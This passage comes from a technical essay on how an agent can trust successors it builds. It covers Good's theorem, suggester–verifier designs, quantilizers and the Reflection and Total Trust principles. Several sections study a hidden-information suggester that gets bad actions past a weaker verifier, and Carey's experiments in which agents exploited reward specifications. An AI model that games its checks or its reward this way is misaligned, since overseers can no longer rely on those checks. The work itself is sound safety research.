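The parent must also be able to install the successor it has reasoned about. Soares first assumes that installation succeeds with probability 1, then relaxes this because cosmic rays, unexpected faults or other agents might interfere. The parent then averages the expected utility if installation fails and the expected utility of the successor's fallback policy if it succeeds, weighting each by its probability. This average must be at least the expected utility of the parent's own fallback policy.

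This test can reject a successor whose expected utility is higher than that of the parent's fallback. Suppose that installing the reservoir successor fails with probability 0.01, independently of the river, and that failure has a utility of 0. If parent and successor both fall back on keeping the gate shut, the parent calculates 0.99 × 6.5 = 6.435, which is below 6.5. The proof fails, even though a successor that opens the gate unless the reading is low would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 8.6 = 8.514. The parent can count only the successor's fallback, because it has not shown how often the suggester will find something better. If the successor's fallback were itself "open unless the reading is low", the parent could count the full 8.514 and approve.

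Soares also describes a setting that satisfies his conditions, a simulated grid called Botworld where robots run programs and can build other robots. A robot that knows Botworld's rules well enough can prove that a robot it builds will run the program it installs.

### Good's theorem

A maximiser chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, so the parent can compare a maximising successor with the best option available now. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that when a maximiser chooses from a fixed set of actions, making a free observation first gives it at least as much expected utility as choosing immediately.

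To see why, let a* be the agent's best action now, and let e be any possible result of the observation. After learning e, the agent can still take a*. It will do something else only if that has at least as much expected utility given e. So for every e, the action it then chooses is at least as good in expectation as a*. Averaging over the results gives

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)].

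On the left, the agent picks the best action separately for each result, while on the right it picks one action for all of them. The gain is strictly positive unless some single action is best for every result that has positive probability. In the reservoir case, the gauge raises expected utility from 6.5 to 8.6, a gain of 2.1. In the example with utilities of 8, 2 and 0, a maximiser gains nothing from seeing the state, because acting is best in both states.

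Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains the proof by analogy with tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income can apply one set of tax rates across the United States or choose the best set for each state. If every state's income is at least as high under its own rates as under the shared ones, so is the country's total.

Ahmed and Salow also consider a bettor who hears a free tip about the racehorse Red Rum. Suppose a $1 bet wins or loses $1 and the bettor gives the horse a 0.5 probability of winning, so betting has an expected gain of 0. For illustration, suppose also that the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and that the horse's probability of winning is 0.8 after a forecast of a win and 0.2 after a forecast of a loss. A bettor who bets only after a forecast of a win expects to gain 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30. The tip still has a 0.1 probability of leading to a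 losing bet, because the theorem guarantees an improvement only in expectation and not in every case.

The bettor needs to have a probability for the horse winning after each forecast and use it correctly, but the tipster does not have to be reliable. If the two probabilities were swapped, the bettor would bet after a forecast of a loss and expect the same $0.30.

A plot of the value of the bettor's best option against the probability of a win shows the same result. The line is flat at $0 up to a probability of 0.5, then rises to $1 at a probability of 1. The tip moves the probability from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, which average 0.5. But the bettor gains at 0.8 and loses nothing at 0.2, because the bettor can always decline the bet. A curve that bends upward like this is *convex*, and spreading out the probabilities while keeping their average the same can never lower the curve's average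 value.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms uses convexity to extend the theorem to agents that cannot say in advance what they might observe. Such an agent only needs to believe that the coming change in its probabilities will be a form of learning. Roughly, this means that if it were told its later probability for a claim, it would adopt that probability now, as Reflection requires.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes how Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is already correct relative to that evidence. The idea behind Good's theorem is older than his paper. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s in a note he never published. In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson argued that someone who makes a series of bets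 can expect at least as much total gain with more information as with less. Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

### What Good's theorem requires

The observation must be free in every sense, which Ahmed and Salow take to include time and lost opportunities as well as money. It must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which leaves the match useless.

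The agent must also be certain that it will respond properly to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst action. Neither should expect to benefit from new evidence. The reservoir successor that read the gauge correctly but used it backwards had the same defect as the compulsive loser.

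Good's proof also assumes that the agent will learn which one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities is true. It uses Savage's decision theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by the probabilities of states that its choice does not affect. Without these assumptions, free information can lower expected utility.

When a successor gathers the evidence, the parent must establish that the successor shares its prior and utilities, conditions on true evidence and maximises expected utility. The successor must also have all the options the parent would have had. A successor able to open the gate but not to keep it shut could do worse than the parent, because the proof depends on a* remaining available.

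If the conditions hold, the parent can prove that the reservoir successor's expected utility is at least 6.5 without knowing anything about how informative the gauge is. To prove a higher bound, it needs to know something about the gauge. For example, if the gauge shows only whether the river is high, the best policy is to open the gate when the river is high and keep it shut otherwise. That policy has an expected utility of 7.7, so a parent that knew this about the gauge could set t at 7.7 but no higher.

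### A chain of three agents

The successor may build its own successor. Suppose agent A builds agent B, which observes i and builds agent C. C learns i from B, also observes j, and then acts. All three have the same prior and utilities, and C's action always has an expected utility of at least t given both i and j.

B can apply the threshold theorem to C. For any i, B's expected utility from building C is an average, over the possible values of j, of numbers that are all at least t, so it is also at least t. A can then apply the theorem to B, treating "build C" as B's action, and conclude that the whole arrangement has an expected utility of at least t, without knowing what B will observe or what C will do. The same argument, working backwards from the last agent, covers any finite number of successors.

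In the lock example, the guarantee can grow along the chain of successors. Suppose B learns the last digit and C learns the first. If B passes its digit on, C knows the whole code and the expected utility is 1. Otherwise, C has to choose among ten codes and the expected utility is 0.1.

Agents can also disagree about a successor when it lacks information that its builder had. Suppose t is 5 and the earlier action still has a utility of 8 in one state and 2 in the other. B sees the state but C does not, and C acts because it expects 5. A would approve of C, since A also expects 5. But in the second state, B expects only 2 from C. If B insists on at least 5, it will do nothing in that state instead of building C, which brings A's expected utility back down to 4. The argument for three agents avoids this problem because C knows everything B knew, so B's estimate is an average of C's estimates.

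Small risks of failure accumulate over a long chain of handovers. Suppose each handover works with probability 0.99, failure is unrelated to the observations, and no outcome has a utility below 0. The guaranteed expected utility is then 0.99² × t, or about 0.98t, after two handovers and about 0.37t after 100.

The backward argument works only if the chain has a last agent. Without one, requiring each agent to do at least as well as a fallback does not prevent the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent that fully trusts successors of the same design can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing the button, even when pressing it is the fallback. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* also considers only finite chains when describing how much is known about agents that rely on proofs, and adds that the probabilistic setting is far less explored.

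Fallenstein and Soares also outline a way to justify an unlimited series of rewrites. It uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems of the form "for every number n, this holds", where a computer could check the claim for any given n. The agents therefore avoid both the steady loss of strength in a descending chain and the false belief that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's reversed chain produced.

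A comparison of expected utilities can take this form if the agent *discounts* the future, giving later steps smaller weights with a finite sum. Suppose the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are all computable fractions. After any number of steps, a computer can then calculate the discounted utility so far and the most that the remaining steps could add. A proposed action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when its total so far, plus that maximum, is never below the fallback's total so far, however many steps one counts for each. A computer can check each of these comparisons, so the parent can trust a successor's proof in the next theory that its action is at least as good as its fallback.

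## When hidden information decides which action gets approved

The threshold theorem assumes that the successor's choice reveals nothing beyond the observation it conditions on. That assumption can fail when one part of the successor picks an action and another part, which knows less, checks it. Every action may then look good to the checker even though the ones it approves turn out badly.

### The suggester and the verifier

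Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft discusses agents divided into a suggester and a verifier. The division is attractive because checking is often much easier than searching. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may be infeasible, but a computer can check two proposed factors instantly by multiplying them. The parent therefore needs to understand only the verifier, however large or obscure the suggester is.

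The draft warns that the design would break down outside logic, because expected utility, unlike proof, is not monotonic.

This happens with the two registers if a wrong answer loses 4 instead of 1000. For a verifier that knows only the sum, the expected payoff from answering "5" is then ¼ × 20 − ¾ × 4 = 2. The verifier approves because this is better than silence. A suggester that has also seen the product knows that "5" will lose 4.

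The verifier's arithmetic is correct. The statement "given a sum of 8, the expected payoff of answering 5 is 2" remains true after someone learns the product, and a proof of it remains valid, but that expected payoff is no longer the right number to act on.

### Ten boxes

Suppose the successor may open one of ten closed boxes. Each box independently has a utility of 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The default is to open none, which has a utility of 0. The verifier cannot see inside the boxes, so it values each one at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If t is 5, it approves whichever box the suggester proposes.

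What the parent gets depends entirely on how the suggester chooses.

| How the suggester chooses | Probability that the box is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1 | 8 |
| Sees inside and picks a good box if there is one | 0.0000000001 | Almost 10 |
| Sees inside and picks a bad box if there is one | 0.651 | −3.03 |

The probability of at least one bad box is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.651, so the hostile suggester produces an expected utility of 0.349 × 10 − 0.651 × 10, or about −3.03. If it can also stay silent when all ten boxes are good, expected utility falls to 0.651 × (−10) = −6.51. In both cases, the parent would do better to leave the boxes shut.

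To do this damage, the hostile suggester must know what is in the boxes and have more than one to choose from. If it could not see inside, its choice would be no worse than a random one, and the parent would still expect 8. With only one box to propose, the expected utility also stays at 8. It falls to 6.2 with two boxes, to 4.58 (already below t) with three, and below 0 with seven.

A suggester can cause the same loss without being hostile. Suppose the bad boxes contain lead and the suggester always proposes the heaviest box, perhaps because its designers once found that heavy boxes held more. It will then propose a bad box whenever there is one.

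### The condition the verifier left out

Let U(k) be the utility of opening box k, and let S be the box the suggester proposes. The verifier compared E[U(k)] with t. It needed to compare E[U(k) | S = k], the expected utility of box k given that the suggester proposed it. By the law of total expectation, the expected utility of the whole arrangement is

E[U(S)] = Σₖ P(S = k) × E[U(k) | S = k].

If every conditional expectation on the right is at least 5, so is E[U(S)]. But the verifier has shown only that every E[U(k)] is at least 5, and those numbers do not appear in the formula. When the suggester chooses without knowing the contents, E[U(k)] and E[U(k) | S = k] are equal, so confusing them does no harm. When it can see inside, they can differ greatly. If the hostile suggester picks evenly among the bad boxes, and evenly among all ten when none is bad, then E[U(k)] is 8 and E[U(k) | S =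 k] is −3.03 for every box.

### Buying from someone who knows more

Economists call a similar problem *adverse selection*. In a 1970 paper on used cars, George Akerlof described a market where owners know the quality of their cars but buyers don't. In his example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides.

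Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with quality below 1 want to sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and the average value to a buyer is 0.75. A buyer who pays 1 expects to lose 0.25. Lowering the price does not help, because it drives out the better cars that remain. At any price p, the cars on offer are worth only 0.75p to a buyer on average, so no trade takes place.

A buyer who valued a car at 1.5, the average for all cars, would make the same mistake as the verifier. The owner's willingness to sell is evidence about the car, just as the proposal is evidence about the box. Akerlof's buyers know why owners sell and can protect themselves by refusing to buy. The verifier can also refuse every proposal, but then it loses the 10 that a friendly suggester would have obtained.

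Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem extends this reasoning to traders who have the same prior, have already exhausted the gains from trade, and then each receive private information. If they all know that everyone is willing to make a further trade, all know that everyone knows it, and so on, then the trade can't make any of them strictly better off in expectation. Roughly, each trader can infer that a bargain the others are willing to make is a bad one to accept.

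If the verifier knew that the suggester's interests were exactly opposed to its own, it should reject every proposal the suggester hoped to benefit from, by similar reasoning. But the theorem assumes that no mutual gains remain, and with a friendly suggester many do, since opening a good box benefits both parts of the agent. The verifier therefore needs some belief about the suggester to tell whether a proposal is good or bad news.

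### Showing the verifier more

The simplest fix is to give the verifier the suggester's information. If the verifier can look inside each proposed box, it will approve only good ones, and the worst a hostile suggester can do is leave the parent with the default. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's expected-utility formalism takes this approach by requiring the successor to observe every uncertain quantity before it chooses.

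To achieve this, they accepted a serious limitation. Their formalism cannot give an uncertain quantity a prior probability, so the quantity has no value until the observation arrives. If the system assigned it 0.7 beforehand and a sensor later reported 1, the system would have to accept that 0.7 = 1.

Sharing everything may also be impossible. If the suggester's advantage comes from months of computation, a small verifier cannot repeat the work. The suggester could send a summary, but it could choose what to include. Suppose a scanner correctly identifies a box as good or bad with probability 0.8, independently each time, and the verifier receives two genuine scans of one box, both showing "good". If those were the only scans, the probability that the box was bad would fall from 0.1 to about 0.007. But if the suggester ran 20 scans and sent only two that showed "good", they would be nearly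 worthless as evidence, because even a bad box would produce at least two such scans with probability 0.93.

A hostile suggester can waste utility even when the verifier is fully informed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an agent that must reach an expected utility of t = 2 × 10¹⁵ and finds an action that guarantees 10¹⁶. It could take that action with probability 0.3, do nothing with probability 0.6 and destroy 10¹⁶ units of utility with probability 0.1. The average is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵, so the plan passes. This waste never takes the expected utility below t, and a parent can reduce it by raising t.

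### Modelling the suggester

A verifier that cannot see inside the boxes could instead calculate the missing conditional expectation if it knew how likely the suggester is to propose each box for each possible set of contents. These probabilities are easy to work out if the suggester always picks the heaviest box. If the suggester searches better than the verifier can, working them out requires studying the suggester and predicting its decisions, which the design was meant to make unnecessary for the parent.

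It may be enough for the verifier to know that the suggester is at most r times as likely to propose a given box when that box is bad as when it is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a proposed box is bad is then at most 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9). If r is 1, this bound is 0.1, and the verifier can keep its estimate of 8. A threshold of 5 requires the probability to be at most 0.25, so r can be at most 3. The hostile suggester in the example has an r of about 16.8.

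A bound on r doesn't specify which box the suggester will propose, so it is consistent with the Vingean principle. But it is still a belief about the suggester's motives and judgement, and the verifier needs grounds for it. A long record of good proposals would help if the suggester always chose in the same way, but much less if the suggester knew about the record and could behave well until a more important choice came along.

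### Adding up what could go wrong

The parent can also prove a bound that holds for every suggester. Define the loss from box k as 10 − U(k), which is 0 for a good box and 20 for a bad one. Losses are never negative, so the loss from the chosen box cannot exceed the sum of the losses from all the boxes on the menu. Taking expectations,

E[U(S)] ≥ 10 − Σₖ E[10 − U(k)].

Suppose the chance that a box is bad is 0.001 instead of 0.1. Each box then has an expected loss of 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so the total for ten boxes is 0.2 and expected utility is guaranteed to be at least 9.8. This holds even if the parent knows nothing about the suggester and the boxes are not independent. The bound is close to the actual value when the boxes are independent and the suggester is the hostile one, which gives an expected utility of about 9.801.

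For the original boxes, the expected losses sum to 10 × 2 = 20, and the guarantee is −10. That is the worst possible outcome, so the guarantee rules out no outcome.

The same happens to very safe boxes on a large menu. With a failure chance of 0.001 per box, the parent can guarantee 5 for up to 250 boxes but nothing useful for 1,000. Realistic menus are much larger, because plans consist of many smaller decisions. Twenty yes-or-no decisions make 1,048,576 possible plans. To guarantee 5 over all of them in this way, each plan's failure chance could be no more than about one in 4.2 million. Each further yes-or-no decision would halve that limit.

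The sum can be far too pessimistic when failures occur together. Suppose there is a 0.001 probability that someone has tampered with the whole room, making every box bad, and that otherwise every box is good. A hostile suggester then gains nothing from its choice, and the expected utility is 9.98 even with a million boxes. The loss depends on the probability that at least one option on the menu is bad. The parent can get a better bound than the sum if it can show that the options share their causes of failure.

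### Requiring a bound in every state

Alternatively, the verifier can demand a proof that an action has a utility of at least t in every state the verifier considers possible. If the verifier's list of states is complete, it includes the true state, so the bound holds however the suggester uses its knowledge to choose an action and however many actions it chooses from.

This goes back to acting on proofs and has the same drawback. Each of the ten boxes might be bad, so the verifier approves none of them and the parent gets 0. Making the boxes safer does not help, because a box with a one-in-a-million chance of being bad still fails the test.

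The parent can relax the requirement by setting aside a single list of exceptional states for all actions. If every approved action has a utility of at least t outside the list, the listed states have a total probability of ε, and utility never falls below m, then E[U(S)] is at least (1 − ε) × t + ε × m. In the tampered room, t is 10, ε is 0.001 and m is −10. If each action had its own exceptions, the parent would have to list them all, and a large menu of actions would again make ε too big.

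### Choosing at random from a trusted distribution

Randomness can limit the suggester's influence even when the menu is huge. Suppose a million boxes each have a failure chance of 0.001. The verifier draws ten at random and lets the suggester choose one of them. Because the draw doesn't depend on the boxes' contents, the expected losses of the ten boxes still sum to 0.2. The parent's guarantee returns to 9.8, even if the suggester knows which boxes are bad.

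Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, developed a related design called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a base distribution γ over actions, which might reflect how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent. Taylor was concerned about an agent whose utility function leaves out something its operators care about, such as a program that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The omitted costs are like the contents of the boxes because the check on the action does not account for them.

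The bound holds because the quantilizer can raise the probability of any single action only a little. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of action a.

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under γ. Picking among them in proportion to γ means dividing each one's probability by q.
2. Every other action gets a probability of 0. An action on the boundary may be only partly included, which gives it less than γ(a)/q. So the quantilizer's probability for any action, Q(a), is at most γ(a)/q.
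3. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up, Σₐ Q(a) × c(a) is at most (1/q) × Σₐ γ(a) × c(a).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent drew an action directly from γ. This factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

These steps work for any ranking of the actions, so the bound holds even if a hostile suggester with hidden information does the ranking, as long as it cannot influence γ or the final random draw. We can apply the argument separately to each possible set of hidden facts and then average the results.

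In the original ten-box example, let γ give each box a probability of 0.1. The suggester names a set of boxes and the verifier opens one of them at random. A random box has an expected loss of 2, so the guarantee is 10 − 2/q.

| Boxes the suggester must name | q | Guaranteed expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −10 |

If the suggester names a single box, the bound is the same empty one that comes from adding up the losses. If it must name four, the parent is guaranteed 5. A friendly suggester can almost always find four good boxes, so the parent still gets almost 10 from it.

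### Where the quantilizer's guarantee gives out

The proof needs hidden costs that are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the hidden part of an action's value can also be positive. Let U(a) be the value the agent knows about and I(a) the hidden part, so that the true value is U(a) + I(a). Suppose the average of I under the base distribution is at least −k, and no action has a hidden value above c. The guarantee is then

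E[true value] ≥ E[U] − k/q − ((1 − q)/q) × c,

where both expectations are for the quantilizer's choice. If c is 0, this is Taylor's bound.

Even a small c can make a large difference. With k at 0.02 and q at 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 0.2 when c is 0, but it can be as high as 9.2 when c is 1. The loss can be larger because ordinary actions might have hidden benefits that offset the harm done by the top 10 per cent. If the other 90 per cent each had a hidden value of 1 and the top 10 per cent each had −9.2, the average would still be 0.9 − 0.92 = −0.02. Carey proves that when hidden benefits have no upper limit, every strategy except copying the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly.

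When the limit c exists, however, no strategy has a better guarantee than a suitably chosen quantilizer. Other ways of mixing imitation with maximisation can be much worse, because if an agent gives any probability to an action that never occurs in the base distribution, the average harm under that distribution does not limit how harmful the action might be.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the designer's real aim. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited the difference. One drove a car up the right-hand hill and stayed there instead of finishing, because it was rewarded for being further to the right. A walking agent, rewarded for the angle of its ankle, leaned forward and fell over. A third trapped a pinball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which learned from human play, achieved more of the real aim than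 the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better only in the walking task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. The quantilizers tested were only approximations, so these results do not contradict the proof, but they suggest that the guarantee may be hard to obtain in practice.

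The bound's usefulness also depends on the base distribution, γ. If γ often leads to disaster, limiting expected cost to ten times that of γ gives little protection. MIRI adds that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. One danger of repetition is that the factor of ten can multiply with each choice. Over five choices, an agent with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under γ.

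The same limit applies to decisions about successors. An agent required only to reach a threshold might do so by building a maximiser. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under γ. For example, if γ gives the action a probability of 0.0001, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most 0.001. But the same bound would apply to building a good successor if that were equally unlikely under γ.

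A quantilizer also limits the benefit of hidden information. In the example of the lock with 100 equally likely codes, a successor that has read the card can open it every time. But if γ is uniform over the codes and q is 0.4, the successor has to name 40 codes and let the verifier try one at random. The lock then opens with probability 1/40, or 0.025, compared with 0.01 for a blind guess. The quantilizer caps each action's probability at 2.5 times its probability under γ, which limits how much a friendly suggester can help as well as how much a hostile one can harm.

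## What the parent must believe about the successor's judgement

A parent that has good reason to trust its successor's judgement would not need a quantilizer's limits. A shared prior provides that reason. Without a shared prior, something else has to connect the successor's estimates to the parent's.

Suppose the successor has the parent's utilities, so that only its judgement is in doubt. Every night it finds an action that has a utility of 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. It gives success a probability of 0.9, so it reports an expected utility of 9. If the parent knew of this report, it would give success a probability of 0.5 and calculate an expected utility of 5. The successor's estimate exceeds the threshold t = 8 every night, but the parent's expected utility for the arrangement is only 5. If the default were worth 6, the parent would prefer the successor to do nothing.

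The parent considers this successor overconfident because it started from a different prior, though its observations and arithmetic may all be correct. Excessive pessimism would not endanger the threshold. If the successor reported 8 whenever the parent would expect 9, a guarantee of at least 8 would still hold.

### Reflection

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, *Reflection*, about how an agent should regard its own later opinions. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as

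P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r,

where P₀ is the agent's present probability function and P₁ its later one. Given that it will later have probability r for a claim A, the agent should have probability r for A now. It follows that its present probability must equal the average of its possible later ones. If its later probability will be either 0.1 or 0.9 and its present one is 0.3, it must think 0.9 has a probability of 0.25, because 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

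The same principle can cover expectations and a separate successor. Let Ê[X] be whatever the successor expects a quantity X to be when it acts, and let E be the parent's expectation. Reflection then requires E[X | Ê[X] = x] = x. This fails for the overconfident successor, because the parent expects 5 on learning that the successor expects 9. If the parent satisfies Reflection towards the successor's entire probability function, the threshold theorem holds without a shared prior. Whenever the successor expects its chosen action to be worth at least t, the parent will too on learning the successor's probabilities.

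Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent would accept even though together they guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its later probability for A will be 0.9, and its current probability for A, conditional on that, is 0.5. For $0.50, it sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The sale is cancelled unless the later probability is 0.9. If it is 0.9, the agent will buy the ticket back for $0.90, losing $0.40 whether or not A is true. The bookmaker also bets the agent $0.20 at even odds that the later probability will not be 0.9. The agent therefore loses $0.20 overall whether or not its later probability is 0.9.

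### When later beliefs are worse

Despite the Dutch book argument for it, Reflection can give absurd results, and Briggs collects the standard counterexamples. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain they will take it tomorrow should not be 0.99 confident today that they can fly. William Talbott described a diner who is eating spaghetti but will later forget the meal, remembering only that they have spaghetti on 10 per cent of evenings. The diner should not lower their probability of having spaghetti tonight to 0.1 while the plate is in front of them.

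In a case described by Frank Arntzenius, an agent becomes less certain of something it knew without losing any memory. A coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, monks will replace the memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. A traveller who goes by the mountains knows the route on the way, but after arriving gives it a probability of only 0.5, even though the memories are accurate. A successor whose memory might have been overwritten is in the same position.

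These agents would accept van Fraassen's losing bets. According to Briggs, that reveals *self-doubt* rather than incoherence, where self-doubt is an agent's suspicion that it will be incoherent. Someone about to take the drug LSQ has good reason to suspect this.

Briggs proves that Reflection holds if the agent is certain that it will update by conditioning its present probabilities on what it learns, and that what it learns will be true. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its own present probabilities and that exactly one of its possible bodies of evidence will arrive. Under these assumptions, if the agent's later probability for A is r, it has received evidence on which its present conditional probability for A is r. Several bodies of evidence may lead to r, but the average of these conditional probabilities is still r.

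Otherwise the agent should subtract a correction:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Here Dᵣ is the average amount by which r exceeds the probability that the agent now thinks the evidence would justify. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90 per cent sure that Persi, a persuasive magician, knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and you will completely believe whatever he reports. Given that you will later become certain of heads, the probability you should now assign to heads is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so Dᵣ is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. For LSQ, the correction cancels the drug's whole effect and leaves your present probability of flying unchanged. In the version for expectations, the correction for the overconfident successor is 4.

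A correction near zero does not always indicate good judgement because, as Briggs points out, expected overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The formula follows from the probability calculus alone, so the parent cannot use it to find out how overconfident a successor is. To calculate the correction, the parent must already know what it would believe given each body of evidence the successor might have, and a parent that can work this out has little need of the successor's judgement.

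Sometimes the earlier opinion deserves more trust than the later one. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds a principle for forgetting, drunkenness and other changes for the worse, in which the later self adopts the earlier self's probabilities on learning what they were. This principle and Reflection cannot both apply unless nothing has changed, and Spohn leaves the agent to decide which state is better. A parent can therefore use Reflection only after judging that the successor is better placed than itself.

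### Whether the change could be learning

The parent may not know what evidence the successor will get, but it may be able to list the probability functions the successor might end up with. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) asks when a change from one probability function to one of several possible later ones could have come from learning which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true, even if the agent cannot express them. He proves that it could exactly when the earlier function is a weighted average of the possible later ones, with the same weights for every claim.

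For example, suppose the parent gives a flood a probability of 0.5 and the successor will end up at either 0.2 or 0.8. With equal weights, these average 0.5, so the change could be learning. If the successor would end up at 0.6 or 0.9, no weighted average could equal 0.5. The parent could not regard such a change as learning, because it already knows the successor will become more confident of a flood whatever happens. The overconfident successor fails for the same reason, since it always gives success a probability of 0.9, while the parent gives 0.5.

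A successor can pass this test and still be useless. Huttegger treats passing it as a necessary condition for genuine learning, and warns that the propositions in his construction may be mathematical artifacts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) contains an example that shows how bad such a successor could be. The parent thinks two states, a and b, are equally likely. The successor assigns a probability of 0.2 to a when the state is a, and 0.8 when the state is b. These average to the parent's 0.5, but the successor always considers the wrong state more likely.

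### A successor that doubts its own judgement

Reflection also fails for some successors that clearly deserve trust. Dorst and colleagues call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its own probabilities are the expert ones. A successor might be modest because it cannot inspect all of its workings or suspects a fault in its reasoning.

They give an example with two states that the parent thinks equally likely. In the reservoir case, these could be a high river and a low river. The successor gives "high" a probability of 0.9 when the river is high and 0.2 when it is low, so it is closer to the truth than the parent in both states. But even when the river is high, the successor gives a probability of 0.1 to the low state, where the right probabilities would be different.

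If the parent learned that the successor gave "high" a probability of 0.9, its own probability would rise to 1, because the successor has that probability only when the river is high. Reflection would instead require 0.9. The same conflict arises with any modest successor, because the parent becomes certain which probability function the successor has when it learns this, while the successor itself is uncertain.

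A popular repair, *New Reflection*, has the parent, on learning the successor's probability function, adopt the probabilities that the successor would have if it learned this too. This allows for modesty but permits far too much. The successor that always bets on the wrong state satisfies New Reflection, because it would become certain of the true state if it learned which probability function it had. The parent would become certain of the same state, but the successor has to act without that information.

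### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues replace the equation in Reflection with an inequality. *Total Trust* requires that, for every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | Ê[X] ≥ t] ≥ t,

whenever the condition has positive probability. On learning that the successor expects X to be at least t, the parent must expect X to be at least t too. Applying this to −X gives the matching condition for upper limits. If the parent learns that the successor expects X to be at most t, it must also expect X to be at most t.

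The modest reservoir successor passes. Let X have the value x when the river is high and y when it is low, with x greater than y. The successor's estimate is 0.9x + 0.1y when the river is high and 0.2x + 0.8y when it is low. If only the first estimate reaches t, the parent learns that the river is high and expects x, which is more than 0.9x + 0.1y. If both reach t, the parent learns nothing and expects 0.5x + 0.5y, which is more than 0.2x + 0.8y. If y is greater than x, the same argument works with the states exchanged.

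Dorst and colleagues arrived at this condition by asking when someone would give an expert power of attorney. They say that an agent *values* an expert if, for every finite set of options, the agent expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities decide as by taking any fixed option in the set. The option chosen must maximise the agent's expected utility, calculated with the expert's probabilities, and if several options tie for best, the condition must hold however the tie is broken. They prove that, when the number of possible states is finite, an agent values an expert if and only if it totally trusts the expert.

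In the earlier reservoir example, opening the gate has utility 6 if the river is high and 4 if it is low, while keeping it shut has utility 0 if the river is high and 10 if it is low. When the river is high, the successor expects 5.8 from opening the gate and 1 from keeping it shut, so it opens the gate. When the river is low, it expects 4.4 from opening the gate and 8 from keeping it shut, so it keeps the gate shut. The parent therefore expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 from delegating, compared with 5 from either always opening the gate or always keeping it shut.

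### Why trust and delegation are equivalent

One half of the proof turns any failure of Total Trust into a choice that the parent should not delegate.

1. Suppose that on learning Ê[X] ≥ t, the parent would expect X to be only a, which is less than t.
2. Pick a number s below t but above both a and every possible successor estimate that falls short of t. This is possible because there are finitely many states.
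3. Offer the successor a choice between X and a certain payment of s. It takes X exactly when Ê[X] is at least t.
4. The parent expects a in those cases and s in the rest. Since a is less than s, the parent would rather take s without consulting the successor.

For the overconfident successor, X is the utility of its action, a is 5 and t is 9. When s is 8, the successor gives up a certain 8 for an action the parent values at 5.

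The other half starts from Total Trust and shows that the parent does not prefer any fixed option to delegating. Let S be the utility of whatever the successor chooses, and suppose for simplicity that there are no ties.

1. Suppose the parent expects some fixed option O to be worth more than S. In at least one state the successor must also expect O to be worth more than S. If it never did, Total Trust applied to S − O with t at 0 would mean that the parent did not either.
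2. Among all the options and all the states the parent thinks possible, find the pair for which the successor's expectation of the option's utility minus S is largest. Call the option A and this largest figure M, which is above 0.
3. In that state the successor must choose A. If it preferred another option, that option would give a figure above M.
4. Now suppose the parent learns that the successor expects A − S to be at least M. By the same reasoning, the successor chooses A in every state where this is true. In those states S is the utility of A, so A − S is 0.
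5. The parent therefore expects A − S to be 0, but Total Trust requires it to expect at least M. This contradiction proves that no such O exists.

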